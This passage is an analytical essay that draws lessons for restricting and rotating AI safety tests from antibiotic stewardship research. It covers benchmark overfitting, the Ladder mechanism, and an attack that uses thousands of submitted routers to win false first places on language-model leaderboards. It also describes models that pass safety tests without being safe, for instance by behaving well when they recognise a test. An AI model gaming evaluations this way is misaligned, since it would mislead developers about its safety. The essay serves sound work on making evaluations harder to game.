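2. If the score beats the published record by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new record.
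3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

If the record is 90%, a submission that scores 90.6% gets the answer "90%", as would one that scores 60%. A submission that scores 91.4% sets a new record of 91%. With one-point steps, the record can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive, so there are far fewer possible histories than with exact scores. The error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with no limit on the number of submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) later improved the exponent from 1/3 to 0.4 by adding noise.

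Blum and Hardt also wrote a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, and ran their attack against it with 4,000 hidden labels. Scores on a standard leaderboard soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true scores. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the Ladder and the original leaderboard produced nearly the same ranking. This is a weak test of the method's benefits because that competition had little overfitting.

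### What happened to heavily reused tests

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost a decade, mostly without protections of this kind. The theory allowed for serious overfitting, and researchers tested for it in two projects published in 2019.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for image labellers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

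The drops in accuracy didn't fit the pattern expected from test reuse. The newest models had gone through the most rounds of tuning, so they should have lost the most, but they generally lost slightly less. One of the best ImageNet models dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Each point gained on an old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

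The other project used Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the winner. Comparing the two scores reveals overfitting without new data. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made this comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* for 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000. They found little sign of substantial overfitting. The top submissions showed somewhat more, but typically less than one percentage point.

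One of the exceptions Roelofs and colleagues found was a competition whose public test had 90 items. In another, about 4,000 items came from the brain recordings of only seven people, so the effective size was much smaller than 4,000. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for competitions scored on accuracy, and many safety benchmarks are smaller.

Later work mostly reaches the same conclusion. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) interprets the 2019 results as showing that reuse was not the main problem, and describes them as deeply surprising. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automated searches for the best training settings, where a program repeatedly consults the same validation score. About 60% of the searches showed no overfitting to that score (overtuning), but the other 40% showed at least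 some, so the effect is real, though often small.

Several explanations may each be partly right. Blum and Hardt point out that a researcher who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the old best is in effect following the Ladder. Mania and colleagues credit the similarity between models, and also cite evidence that overfitting is harder when a test has many possible answers, as ImageNet does with its long list of objects. That last effect is presumably weaker for a safety test that marks each response as safe or unsafe.

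### More criteria give more ways to be best

The Ladder explanation relies on a single definition of "best." *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines what happens when a benchmark reports several scores and its users weigh them differently.

A case with two hazards, using numbers from one of their examples, illustrates their argument. Candidate A fails 10% of the cyberattack items and 90% of the biology items, candidate B fails 40% of each, and candidate C fails 90% of the cyberattack items and 10% of the biology items. If both hazards count equally, B has an average failure rate of 40%, while A and C both have 50%. A Ladder with that fixed weighting would report nothing new when C arrived. But for a user who cares only about biology, C is the best so far by a wide margin, so a benchmark that also serves this user has to report it. With more criteria,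 a long series of candidates can each be the best under some weighting, and reporting each new record reveals a little more about the hidden items.

Allouah and Duchi prove how many items a test needs in the worst case, for a fixed accuracy and confidence, when users can choose any weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions, much as it does for candidates fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of log k, the number of items grows with √k. In between, it rises exponentially with the number of criteria. When k goes from a thousand to a million, log k doubles, while √k grows about 32-fold. Publishing only the name of an approximate winner, without scores, does not avoid the √k growth.

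They also tested the attack on real data from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker takes two existing models with different strengths and builds thousands of routers, each of which sends every prompt to one of the two models at random, so no router is really better at choosing than another. The attacker submits them all, keeps those that get favorable feedback, and builds a final router that sends each prompt to the model most of the kept routers chose.

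In one condition, the benchmark published a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. In the other, it published only new records for the overall score. Allouah and Duchi call the final router a false winner if it ranks first among the genuine models on the reused items but not on held-out ones. They ran 250 trials on each benchmark. For each trial, they took the largest difference between the published best score and the best score on held-out items. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile of these differences.

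| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Score gap, task scores | Score gap, overall score only | False winners, task scores | False winners, overall score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
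| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

The contrast was clearest on HELM Lite, which has the most items of the four benchmarks. It almost never failed with only the overall score published, but failed in nearly every trial with task scores published. In a typical trial, the benchmark released task scores for about 13,000 routers, whereas in most trials no router set a new overall record. The final router never ranked first on held-out items on any benchmark, so every first place it won was false.

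It helped to require a minimum improvement before publishing anything. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut false winners to 66.8% with task scores and to 8.4% with the overall score alone. Larger margins also hide real improvements.

This was a deliberate attack with 32,768 submissions (2,048 for LiveBench), on tests much smaller than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often ordinary development runs into the problem. To find out, someone would have to trace which comparisons guided later models, then check whether the gains held up on new test items. A developer with a few dozen candidates would make far fewer submissions than the attacker did, but its staff may see every score and read every response, which is much richer feedback than the attacker had.

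### Safety benchmarks with a score for each hazard

Many safety benchmarks report separate scores for hazards such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-harm. The most immediate drawback is that each score rests on fewer items. If 1,000 items are split equally among ten hazards, each score rests on 100 items, and its typical error at a true pass rate of 90% is three points, compared with 0.95 points for a single score on all 1,000. If errors are independent, the highest scorer among 20 equally safe candidates on any one hazard will then score, on average, more than five points above its true pass rate.

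Whether such a benchmark also incurs the √k penalty depends on how people use the scores. Allouah and Duchi show that if users compare models on only one criterion at a time, the penalty reaches that scale only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. With ten hazards and a five-point step, the ten separate records can improve at most 200 times in total, only ten times the 20 improvements possible for a single overall score.

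The danger comes from releasing each candidate's full set of scores and letting the developer decide afterwards which trade-off is best. One candidate wins because it scores well on cyberattacks, the next because it is balanced, and a third because someone has decided that biology matters most. A developer can avoid most of this danger by fixing the weighting, or a pass mark for each hazard, before testing begins. We can't use the theorem to work out how many hazards are too many for a real benchmark, because the constant in front of log k is unspecified.

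### What a larger test cannot fix

All of these results concern the difference between a model's score on the test items and its score on the whole population of similar items. They don't show whether that population is the right one. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may pass all 1,000 items, and it would pass a million more from the same source. The formula would then give a narrow margin of error around a score of 100%, but the model would still be unsafe. Adding more items of the same kind also won't lower the false-pass rate if those items can't detect what is wrong with the unsafe candidates.

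The 2019 evidence suggests that differences between the test data and the data a model later receives are a bigger worry than reuse. Heavy reuse did little harm to the image benchmarks, but a slight, unintended change in how people chose the images lowered the models' accuracy on ImageNet by 11 to 14 points. Roelofs and colleagues also suspect that such differences are the more pressing problem. A safety test's prompts probably differ from real use much more than two sets of photographs gathered by the same procedure differ from each other.

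Testing on new items from the same source will correct a lucky score and expose a candidate that fits only the old items. It will not detect an inherited false pass if the trait that produced it works on every item of that kind.

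## Restricting exposure to a drug and to a test

Thresholdout and the Ladder limit what a developer learns from each run of a test. Hospitals that want to protect a drug start with a simpler step, using it less. This works only if doctors do prescribe less and resistance then falls. The evidence that doctors can prescribe less is much better than the evidence that resistance falls.

### Getting doctors to prescribe less

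The best evidence on prescribing is in *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 221 studies, 58 of them randomised trials. Some hospitals used restriction, meaning rules such as requiring approval for a drug. Others used what the review calls enablement, meaning advice or feedback for doctors.

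In the trials, most of which tested enablement, the share of patients treated according to the hospital's antibiotic policy rose from 43% to 58%. The length of treatment fell from 11 days to about nine. About 11% of patients died whether or not their hospital had a programme, so the cuts did no visible harm. Cochrane considers the evidence on prescribing so strong that further trials are unlikely to change the conclusion.

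Restriction also worked, and worked better when combined with advice. But seven studies raised concerns that strict rules delay treatment and damage trust between infection specialists and ward doctors.

### Whether resistance then falls

Cochrane found very little reliable evidence on resistance itself. Across 11 studies of resistant Gram-negative bacteria (one of the two broad groups distinguished by a staining test), the median change was a 12.9% fall, but the middle half of the results ranged from a 35.3% fall to a 25.2% rise.

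A meta-analysis from the same year looks far more encouraging. *Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation* (Baur, Gladstone and colleagues, 2017) pooled 32 hospital studies covering nine million patient-days. After stewardship programmes began, multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria became 51% less common and MRSA, a resistant form of *S. aureus*, 37% less common. Resistant bacteria overall fell by 23% under programmes that restricted antibiotics, but did not change significantly under those that focused on a single class of drug.

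The results look different when Baur and colleagues split them by study design. A ratio below 1 means that resistant bacteria became less common.

| Study design | Studies | Incidence after ÷ incidence before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | 18 | 0.66 | 0.54–0.81 |
| Cohort | 7 | 0.79 | 0.61–1.02 |
| Interrupted time series | 6 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.50 |

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a programme from a change that was already under way. If a hospital starts its programme during an outbreak, resistance will probably fall afterwards whatever the hospital does. An interrupted time series takes many measurements before and after the start date, so researchers can allow for the earlier trend. Together, the six studies of this kind show no reduction in resistance, although some found falls in particular bacteria. Six is a small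 number, and those hospitals may have been unusual, but the favourable average comes mostly from before-and-after comparisons, the design most likely to overstate a programme's effect.

Hand-washing is another reason for caution, because it stops resistant bacteria from spreading between patients regardless of how much of a drug the hospital uses. Programmes that also improved hand hygiene saw a 66% reduction in resistance, compared with 17% for those that didn't.

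Newer work has not settled the matter. McKay, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review of implementing stewardship activities to promote appropriate antimicrobial use*, reviewed 250 studies but required only a simple before-and-after design. Le, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-specific impact of antimicrobial stewardship on antibiotic use and antibiotic resistance*, used a stronger design, comparing four wards that joined the programme with four control wards in each of two Vietnamese hospitals. Pharmacists reviewed prescriptions every week and suggested changes, and doctors accepted 75% of the suggestions at the first hospital and 33% at the second.

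At the first hospital, antibiotic use dropped at once by about 96 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days, measured against the trend that the researchers would otherwise have expected. At the second, overall use did not change. Resistance moved in both directions at both hospitals. At the first, for example, *Klebsiella* became less resistant to carbapenems, a class of powerful broad-spectrum drugs, while *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* became more resistant to them. (Both are common causes of hospital infections.)

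Amábile-Cuevas argues that reducing resistance is the wrong goal for stewardship. He points out that resistance is more common in infections acquired in Mexico than in similar ones acquired in the United States, although the United States consumes nearly four times as many antibiotics. Income, corruption and access to healthcare predict a country's resistance better than its prescribing does. He would keep stewardship programmes, but to protect patients from side effects and save money. He is criticising national and global campaigns, and accepts that a hospital programme may affect resistance to particular drugs in particular bacteria.

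Mexico and the United States differ in so much else that comparing them can't show that prescribing has no effect. In *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, Singer, Gleason and colleagues (2026) adjusted for many such differences using data from 114 countries. For each drug class, they estimated an elasticity, the percentage change in resistance associated with a 1% change in use. It was 0.53 for quinolones, so 10% less use is associated with about 5% less resistance, and 0.02 for tetracyclines, which is close to no relationship.

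Singer and colleagues also compared resistance to each drug with consumption of a different drug. If wealth or sanitation fully explained the correlation between consumption and resistance, consumption of the other drug should have predicted resistance about as well as consumption of the drug itself. It did significantly worse for 26 of the 50 combinations of bacterium and drug tested this way. This is decent evidence for a real link, though they warn that such data can't prove cause.

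The link is still small. Singer and colleagues estimate that 10% lower use of every antibiotic class would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, or 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease. In 14 studies of use within hospitals, the elasticities were close to zero, possibly because patients often bring in resistant bacteria from outside, where the hospital's rules have no effect.

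That explanation gives some grounds for expecting restriction to work better for a private test than for a drug. A hospital controls only a small part of the exposure that its patients' bacteria receive, and Amábile-Cuevas puts agriculture's share of the world's antibiotics at about 70%. A developer that writes its own test and keeps it private controls nearly every use of it. A public benchmark is much more like a drug, because one company's restraint has little effect when everyone else is still using it. (None of these medical sources discusses AI tests. The applications to tests in this section are inferences.)

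### Exposure that nobody intended

Someone who takes an antibiotic for an ear infection also exposes the bacteria living harmlessly in their nose, throat and gut. Biologists call the resulting pressure bystander selection. *Estimating the proportion of bystander selection for antibiotic resistance* (2018) measured it as the share of a species' total exposure to a drug that occurs when that species is not the reason for treatment. For eight of the nine species studied, the share was above 80% for commonly used outpatient drugs. Morley, Woods and Read (2019) point out in *Bystander Selection for Antimicrobial Resistance* that many dangerous infections start from bacteria the patient was already carrying. Resistance that develops in a bystander can therefore harm patients later, although how much harm it causes is still largely unknown.

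To look for the same thing in safety testing, a developer needs to decide what counts as exposure. A run counts only if information from it reaches the people or the training process that will shape future models. Releasing the test items creates the most exposure, because a model can train on them and staff can write training data that resembles them. Exact scores reveal less and pass-or-fail results reveal the least, though someone who sees enough exact scores can still work out a good deal about a hidden test.

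By this standard, many runs count as exposure even though no one meant them to inform a safety decision. An engineer might run the benchmark to check that new software works, read twenty failed responses while fixing a bug, and so learn what the items look like. A marketing team might run four checkpoints to make a chart for a launch and publish the best result, which gives the company a reason to prefer that checkpoint.

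Suppose a developer runs a benchmark 200 times in a year, and only 10 of those runs inform a release decision. If the developer halves the release runs to protect the benchmark, the total falls only to 195. Most of the exposure could come from the other 190 runs, which a policy covering only release decisions would miss. These figures are invented, as developers don't generally publish such counts. A developer could find where to cut by logging every run, including who saw the results and in how much detail.

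Some runs need no restriction because nobody building the next model learns anything from them, as when an outside auditor tests a retired model and keeps the results private. The purpose of a run makes no difference in itself, just as bacteria in the throat are exposed to an antibiotic whatever infection the doctor prescribed it to treat.

### Pressure moves to the substitute

Patients still need treatment when a hospital restricts a drug, so doctors reach for another one. A hospital in Queens, New York, found this out in 1996, when it stopped nearly all use of cephalosporins, a large class of antibiotics, unless a specialist approved. Rahal, Urban and colleagues (1998), in *Class Restriction of Cephalosporin Use to Control Total Cephalosporin Resistance*, compared that year with the one before:

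- Cephalosporin use fell by 80.1%.
- Infection and colonisation with *Klebsiella* resistant to ceftazidime, a cephalosporin, fell by 44.0% across the hospital and by 87.5% in the surgical intensive care unit.
- Infection and colonisation with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* resistant to imipenem, a carbapenem, rose by 68.7%.

According to *Antibiotic controls* (1999), a commentary on the study, doctors had been using more imipenem. One of the editorials it discusses compared the result to squeezing a balloon. Rahal and colleagues still considered the trade-off worthwhile, because all but one of the imipenem-resistant samples responded to some other drug. The study was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, so other factors may have caused part of either change.

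Substitution also happens without a planned restriction. Italy ran short of amoxicillin, a common first-choice antibiotic, in autumn 2022. *Epidemiology, Clinical Microbiology and Antimicrobial Therapy* describes how doctors turned to second-line drugs, which reversed the gains of an earlier stewardship programme.

Developers would almost certainly do the same. A team that can't use a test still needs to know whether its fixes work, so it will tune on whatever else is available. Anthropic does this deliberately when it builds a small evaluation around a problem and doesn't tune on its monitoring and audits. For a developer, substitution can be the whole purpose of restriction. The Queens hospital moved pressure onto a drug that doctors want to save for serious infections, whereas a developer can choose to move it onto a test it doesn't need to preserve.

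This fails if the two tests share a weakness. Suppose a restricted test passes 10% of unsafe models, and a developer tunes its candidates on a public substitute until they all pass it. Of 100 unsafe candidates, 60 have learned to refuse any prompt that contains an alarming word, which also works on the restricted test. Of the other 40, 4 pass the restricted test at the original 10% rate. The restricted test's false-pass rate is now 64%, although nobody has run it. The equivalent in bacteria is cross-resistance, in which resistance to one drug also protects against another.

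Developers can limit a model's indirect exposure to a restricted test by using a substitute that differs from it in format, author and source of items. But the less the two tests have in common, the less accurately results on the substitute predict results on the restricted test. The team may then fix the wrong faults, and the model may fail the restricted test. Developers have to trade some indirect exposure for better prediction, and nobody has measured the best balance.

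### Resting a drug, and resting a test

If use makes a drug less effective, restricting it for a long time might restore its effectiveness. Britain came close to testing this in the 1990s, when it restricted sulphonamides, one of the oldest classes of antibacterial drug. Prescriptions fell from 320,000 a year in 1991 to 7,000 in 1999. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (2001) compared more than 350 samples of *E. coli* from each of those years at one London hospital. The share that was resistant rose from 39.7% to 46.0%. The rise could be chance, but resistance clearly did not collapse.

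*Resistance among Escherichia coli to sulphonamides and other antimicrobials now little used* (Bean, Livermore and colleagues, 2005) found that sulphonamide resistance in the hospital's *E. coli* had not fallen by 2004, when 45.5% were still resistant. Resistance to two other little-used drugs, chloramphenicol and kanamycin, had declined since 1999, so restricting a drug's use does sometimes reduce resistance.

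Resistance can persist after the drug is gone for two reasons. The first is linkage, the main reason in this case according to the 2001 study. The most common sulphonamide-resistance gene sat on large plasmids, at least some of which also carried resistance to other drugs. When a doctor prescribed one of those other drugs, the bacteria that survived kept the whole plasmid, including the sulphonamide-resistance gene. The second is that resistance may put bacteria at very little disadvantage. Resting a drug works only if susceptible bacteria outgrow resistant ones in its absence, and Amábile-Cuevas writes that the disadvantage of resistance is usually negligible.

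Pausing an overused test looks even less promising. Once its items are on the internet, they can enter the training data of any later model, and a year without running the test won't remove them. Staff who have read the items will also remember roughly what they cover.

Training recipes have a form of linkage too. Suppose a team adds a set of training examples because it raises the safety score, and the examples also make the model more polite. The team will still be using those examples years after it stops running the test, because customers like the politeness. If the examples also taught the model to pass the test without being safer, that trait will persist too. Nothing selects against it, because being able to pass an unused test doesn't make the model worse at anything else.

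An overused test should work again if the developer switches to an unrelated family of models, provided that the new family's training data doesn't include the test items and its training recipe doesn't come from the old family. Building a new family is an expensive way to rescue a benchmark. A developer gains far more from keeping a new test unexposed than from pausing the use of an overused one, which suggests restricting some tests from the day they are written.

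### Sorting drugs and tests into groups

The World Health Organization sorts antibiotics into three groups, Access, Watch and Reserve, so that doctors know which to restrict. Access drugs are mostly first or second choices for common infections and carry a lower risk of promoting resistance. Watch drugs carry a higher risk and are meant for a limited set of infections. Reserve drugs are last resorts against bacteria that resist other antibiotics. In 2024, the United Nations General Assembly set a target for Access drugs to make up at least 70% of human antibiotic use worldwide by 2030. The WHO's earlier target was 60% in each country.

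Access drugs made up far less than 70% of antibiotic use in the wards that Le and colleagues studied. Their share in the programme's wards rose from 11.3% to 19.1% at the first hospital and fell from 21.9% to 14.0% at the second. Hospital patients are sicker than most people who take antibiotics, so a hospital would naturally have a lower share than a whole country.

A developer could sort its tests in a similar way.

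| WHO group | Counterpart for tests | Who runs it | What the model's builders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Development tests | Any engineer, every day | Items, responses and scores |
| Watch | Release tests | A separate team, on a few finalists | Pass or fail for each hazard |
| Reserve | Reserve tests | A separate or outside team, once per major release | A single pass or fail |

The developer should expect the development tests to become less informative with repeated use. These tests are meant to find ordinary faults quickly, and passing them should count for little in a release decision. Different authors should write the release tests, using different formats, so that a trick learned in development is less likely to work on them.

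The last row fits less well than it appears to. Doctors rarely use a Reserve drug because they turn to it only after other drugs have failed, whereas a developer would use a reserve test on every model it wants to release, once the model had passed everything else. The developer could save the test for models that have already given cause for suspicion. That would limit the test's exposure, but it would miss a model that falsely passes its release tests and gives no other sign of trouble. Running the test once for each major release seems the better choice. If a model fails, the developer will need another reserve test ready, because revising the model and repeating the same test would turn that test into a release test.

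The 70% target doesn't work for tests. If a developer runs its development tests on 200 candidates, its release tests on 5 and its reserve test on 1, the development tests make up 97% of the 206 runs. The developer could double its release and reserve runs and still meet the target, at 94%. A target share makes sense for antibiotics because sick people need treatment and no government can sensibly cap total use. A developer can instead set a maximum number of runs for each release test and each reserve test.

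### The cost of testing less

Restriction has an obvious drawback. A drug that stays in the cupboard cures nobody, and a test that nobody runs finds no faults.

In medicine, the harm from restricting a drug can be larger than the benefit. Singer and colleagues note that the risk of dying from bacterial disease is more than three times as high in low- and middle-income countries as in rich ones, partly because people can't get antibiotics. In some poor regions, giving antibiotics to whole communities has reduced deaths among infants and young children. In sub-Saharan Africa, cutting antibiotic use by 10% might prevent resistance deaths equal to only 0.34% of all deaths from bacterial disease. A campaign there that made effective drugs harder to get could easily do more harm than good.

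Whether to withhold an antibiotic depends on how likely the patient is to need it. Modlin's scores for COVID-19 patients favoured withholding when 7% had a bacterial infection. On those scores, if p is the chance of bacterial infection, prescribing is worth 100p − 20(1 − p) and withholding is worth −150p + 5(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%, and above that the patient does better with the drug.

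The reasoning transfers to AI, though the numbers don't. A developer that expects a quarter of its candidates to be unsafe is in the position of a doctor on a ward where a quarter of the patients are infected, and has a strong reason to test the candidates. Restriction makes more sense for runs that are unlikely to change a decision, such as a run on a tenth checkpoint that differs from the ninth in one minor setting.

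Late testing also increases the work needed to fix a fault. Suppose training has ten stages and a fault is equally likely to appear in any of them. A developer who tests after every stage can find it straight away, while one who tests only at the end will, on average, have built another four and a half stages on top of it. Frequent development tests avoid most of this extra work, but only for the faults they can detect. If a release test is restricted, faults that only it can detect stay hidden for longer, possibly while the company's own staff are already using the model.

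Doctors can't treat an infection without exposing the bacteria to the drug, but developers can use a test often while the people building the model learn very little from it. A separate team can run a hidden test on every candidate model and report a result only when it is bad enough to require action. The builders still learn something from each warning, and from a long period without one, but far less than they would from seeing every score.

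Cochrane's findings point to a weakness in this arrangement. Hospital programmes that gave doctors feedback were probably more effective than those that didn't. That feedback was about prescribing, so giving it exposed no bacteria to antibiotics. A testing team can safely give similar feedback by telling engineers how many runs they have used and whether they needed them. But the engineers will also want to know which items the model failed, and telling them makes those items unreliable for later tests. If they hear only that the model failed, they will struggle to fix the fault and may come to distrust the testers, much as some ward doctors came to distrust the infection specialists. When the fault is serious, the testers should show the engineers the failed responses and stop relying on those items.

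## Rotating drugs and rotating tests

Restricting one drug or test shifts the pressure to whatever people use instead. Rotation shifts it deliberately, so that no single drug is under pressure for long. Hospitals have tried rotating drugs since the 1980s, but doing so on a fixed schedule has shown little benefit. Rotation may work better for tests, because a developer can change the test between one round of models and the next, while a hospital usually keeps each drug in its rotation for weeks or months.

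### Cycling, mixing and combination therapy

Doctors in intensive care usually start treating a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. A ward can coordinate this empirical treatment in two ways. Under cycling, the ward prefers one drug for several weeks or months, then changes to another. Under mixing, the preferred drug changes from one patient to the next, so patients in neighbouring beds may be taking different drugs. *Antibiotic rotation strategies to reduce antimicrobial resistance in Gram-negative bacteria* (van Duijn and Bonten, 2014) counts both as rotation.

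In combination therapy, a patient takes two or more drugs at once. If one cell in 100 million resists drug A, one in 100 million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, about one cell in 10 quadrillion resists both. Few infections contain close to that many cells. The advantage disappears if one mutation protects against both drugs, or if the patient has already picked up a strain that resists both.

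Beardmore, Peña-Miller and colleagues (2017) note in *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing* that the case for cycling antibiotics resembles the case for crop rotation. Resistant strains are supposed to become less common while a ward isn't using a drug, so that the drug works again when the ward resumes it. Britain's experience with sulphonamides suggests that resistance may not decline.

### The argument against cycling

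In 2004, while hospitals were still running trials of cycling, Bergstrom, Lo and Lipsitch modelled the spread of bacteria through a hospital and argued that cycling would probably fail (*Ecological theory suggests that antimicrobial cycling will not reduce antimicrobial resistance*). They agreed that varied drug use slows resistance, but pointed out that the drugs have to vary on the scale at which bacteria live and spread. If a hospital changes drugs every few months, its annual records show a variety of drugs, but a strain passing from bed to bed is repeatedly exposed to the same one.

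Suppose a ward cycles through three drugs, using each for six weeks, and a strain moves to a new patient once a week. The strain meets a different drug on only one move in six. If doctors instead picked one of the three at random for each patient, it would meet a different drug on two moves in three. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the model.) Cycling could also do harm, because a strain that resists the current drug can spread for weeks among patients who are all taking it.

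The result surprised Bergstrom, who had expected cycling to work in at least some cases. According to the University of Washington's *Cycling antibiotics ineffective study shows* (2004), Bergstrom also noted that many hospitals already mix their drugs unintentionally because their doctors prefer different ones.

Later theorists have questioned how far the argument goes. Beardmore and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the idea that mixing is always best. Suppose 90% of infections resist drug A and 10% resist drug B. If a hospital gives each drug to half its patients, 50% get a drug that works. If it gives everyone B, 90% do. More generally, if a share *a* of patients gets drug A, and shares *p* and *q* of infections resist A and B, then

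share of patients who get a working drug = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)(1 − q)

This is a straight line in *a*, so the best choice is always at one end, where every patient gets the drug that meets less resistance. When resistance shifts enough to change which drug is better, the hospital should switch. This is a kind of cycling, with switches based on resistance data rather than a fixed schedule. The worst policy is also a kind of cycling, in which the hospital always switches to the wrong drug. Mixing falls in between. Beardmore and colleagues conclude that neither cycling nor mixing is better in general, which fits the inconsistent results from hospitals.

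*Informed Switching Strongly Decreases the Prevalence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospital Wards* (Kouyos, Abel zur Wiesch and Bonhoeffer, 2011) simulated switching of this kind in a 20-bed ward. One of the best rules was to use whichever drug had gone longer without a laboratory report of resistance. In most cases this beat both mixing and a 90-day cycle. It worked because resistant strains often die out by chance in such a small ward, and the rule takes advantage when they do. When Kouyos and colleagues removed chance from the model, most of the benefit disappeared. The benefit also shrank as more of the incoming patients carried strains resistant to both drugs.

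Strains resistant to both drugs are a weak point in much of this theory, because no order of the two drugs will help a patient infected with one. McLeod and Gandon (2021) point out that modellers often leave these strains out to keep the mathematics simple, and cite the 2004 model and work by Beardmore's group as examples.

### The trial in eight intensive care units

*The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest trial to compare the two strategies, which ran from 2011 to 2014 in eight intensive care units in Belgium, France, Germany, Portugal and Slovenia. Each unit followed its usual practice for four months, then spent nine months on one strategy and, after a month's break, nine months on the other, in random order. Comparing each unit with itself removes many of the differences between hospitals.

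The units rotated three classes of drug: cephalosporins, carbapenems and the combination piperacillin–tazobactam. During cycling, the preferred class changed every six weeks, and during mixing it changed with every new course of treatment. Once a month, staff swabbed every patient to check for resistant Gram-negative bacteria.

Antibiotic-resistant bacteria were present in 23% of patients during cycling (168 of 745) and 22% during mixing (184 of 853). After adjustment for differences between the periods, the rate under mixing was 1.04 times the rate under cycling (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.29). Death rates were also about the same.

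The null result doesn't seem to come from doctors ignoring the schedule, since they used about twice as much of the carbapenems in the weeks when those drugs were preferred as in the other weeks. But the three classes made up only about 40% of the antibiotics in these units, so most of the pressure on the bacteria came from drugs outside the rotation. The trial was also designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points and enrolled fewer patients than intended, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either strategy.

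Averages for a whole unit can hide what happens to individual patients, so the team later reanalyzed the data. In *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on acquisition*, Van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2022) looked at patients from seven of the units who had no resistant bacteria in their first samples. Such bacteria turned up later in 7.3% of these patients during cycling and 5.1% during mixing. The adjusted odds were 38% lower under mixing, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.38 to 1.00, which puts the difference at the border of statistical significance. Doctors also took fewer samples during mixing, which gave them fewer chances to find resistance. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the result as no difference between cycling and mixing.

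This is weak evidence for mixing at best, and a smaller study slightly favoured cycling. *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use* (Cobos-Trigueros, Solé and colleagues, 2016) followed 969 patients in an eight-bed unit in Barcelona. With an unrelated outbreak excluded, 19.3% of patients picked up resistant or potentially resistant bacteria during mixing and 15.4% during cycling, a difference that could easily be chance.

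### Why some reviews still favour cycling

Some published evidence looks much better for cycling. *The Effect of Antibiotic‐Cycling Strategy on Antibiotic‐Resistant Bacterial Infections or Colonization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) pooled 12 studies from intensive care units, including the European trial. A ratio below 1 favours cycling.

| Cycling compared with | Studies | Resistance under cycling ÷ resistance under the alternative | 95% confidence interval |
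|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' usual choices | 8 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.97 |
| Mixing | 4 | 1.04 | 0.81–1.34 |
| Either | 12 | 0.82 | 0.66–1.04 |

The two comparisons don't conflict, because they answer different questions. The European trial compared two kinds of rotation with each other, and it can't show whether either is better than leaving doctors alone. Perhaps left to themselves doctors lean heavily on one or two drugs, and any organised variety is an improvement. The trial's own figures would fit that idea: before it began rotating drugs, 28% of patients carried resistant bacteria. (This sits awkwardly with Bergstrom's remark that doctors' habits already amount to mixing, though habits presumably differ between hospitals.)

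But every unit began with usual practice, and none kept to it for comparison while the others switched. If resistance was falling for some other reason, the figures would look the same. Ten of the 12 pooled studies used a before-and-after design, which probably exaggerated the benefits of stewardship programmes too. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend neither strategy.

*Cycling Empirical Antibiotic Therapy in Hospitals* (2014), an earlier review by Abel zur Wiesch, Kouyos and colleagues, was more favourable to cycling. Li and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the studies it included. Some involved newborns or patients with blood diseases, and in one the hospital restricted two failing drugs until they worked again, which isn't cycling in the usual sense.

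A German guideline from 2016, *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital*, advises against using cycling to reverse a serious resistance problem or control an outbreak, but says that balanced use of several drugs may help. *Effects of Antibiotic Cycling Policy on Incidence of Healthcare-Associated MRSA* (2019) supports the advice against cycling. Researchers used one hospital's own records to choose a cycle that should have reduced MRSA, but the number of new hospital cases rose during the cycle and fell again when the old policy returned.

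### When alternation could work

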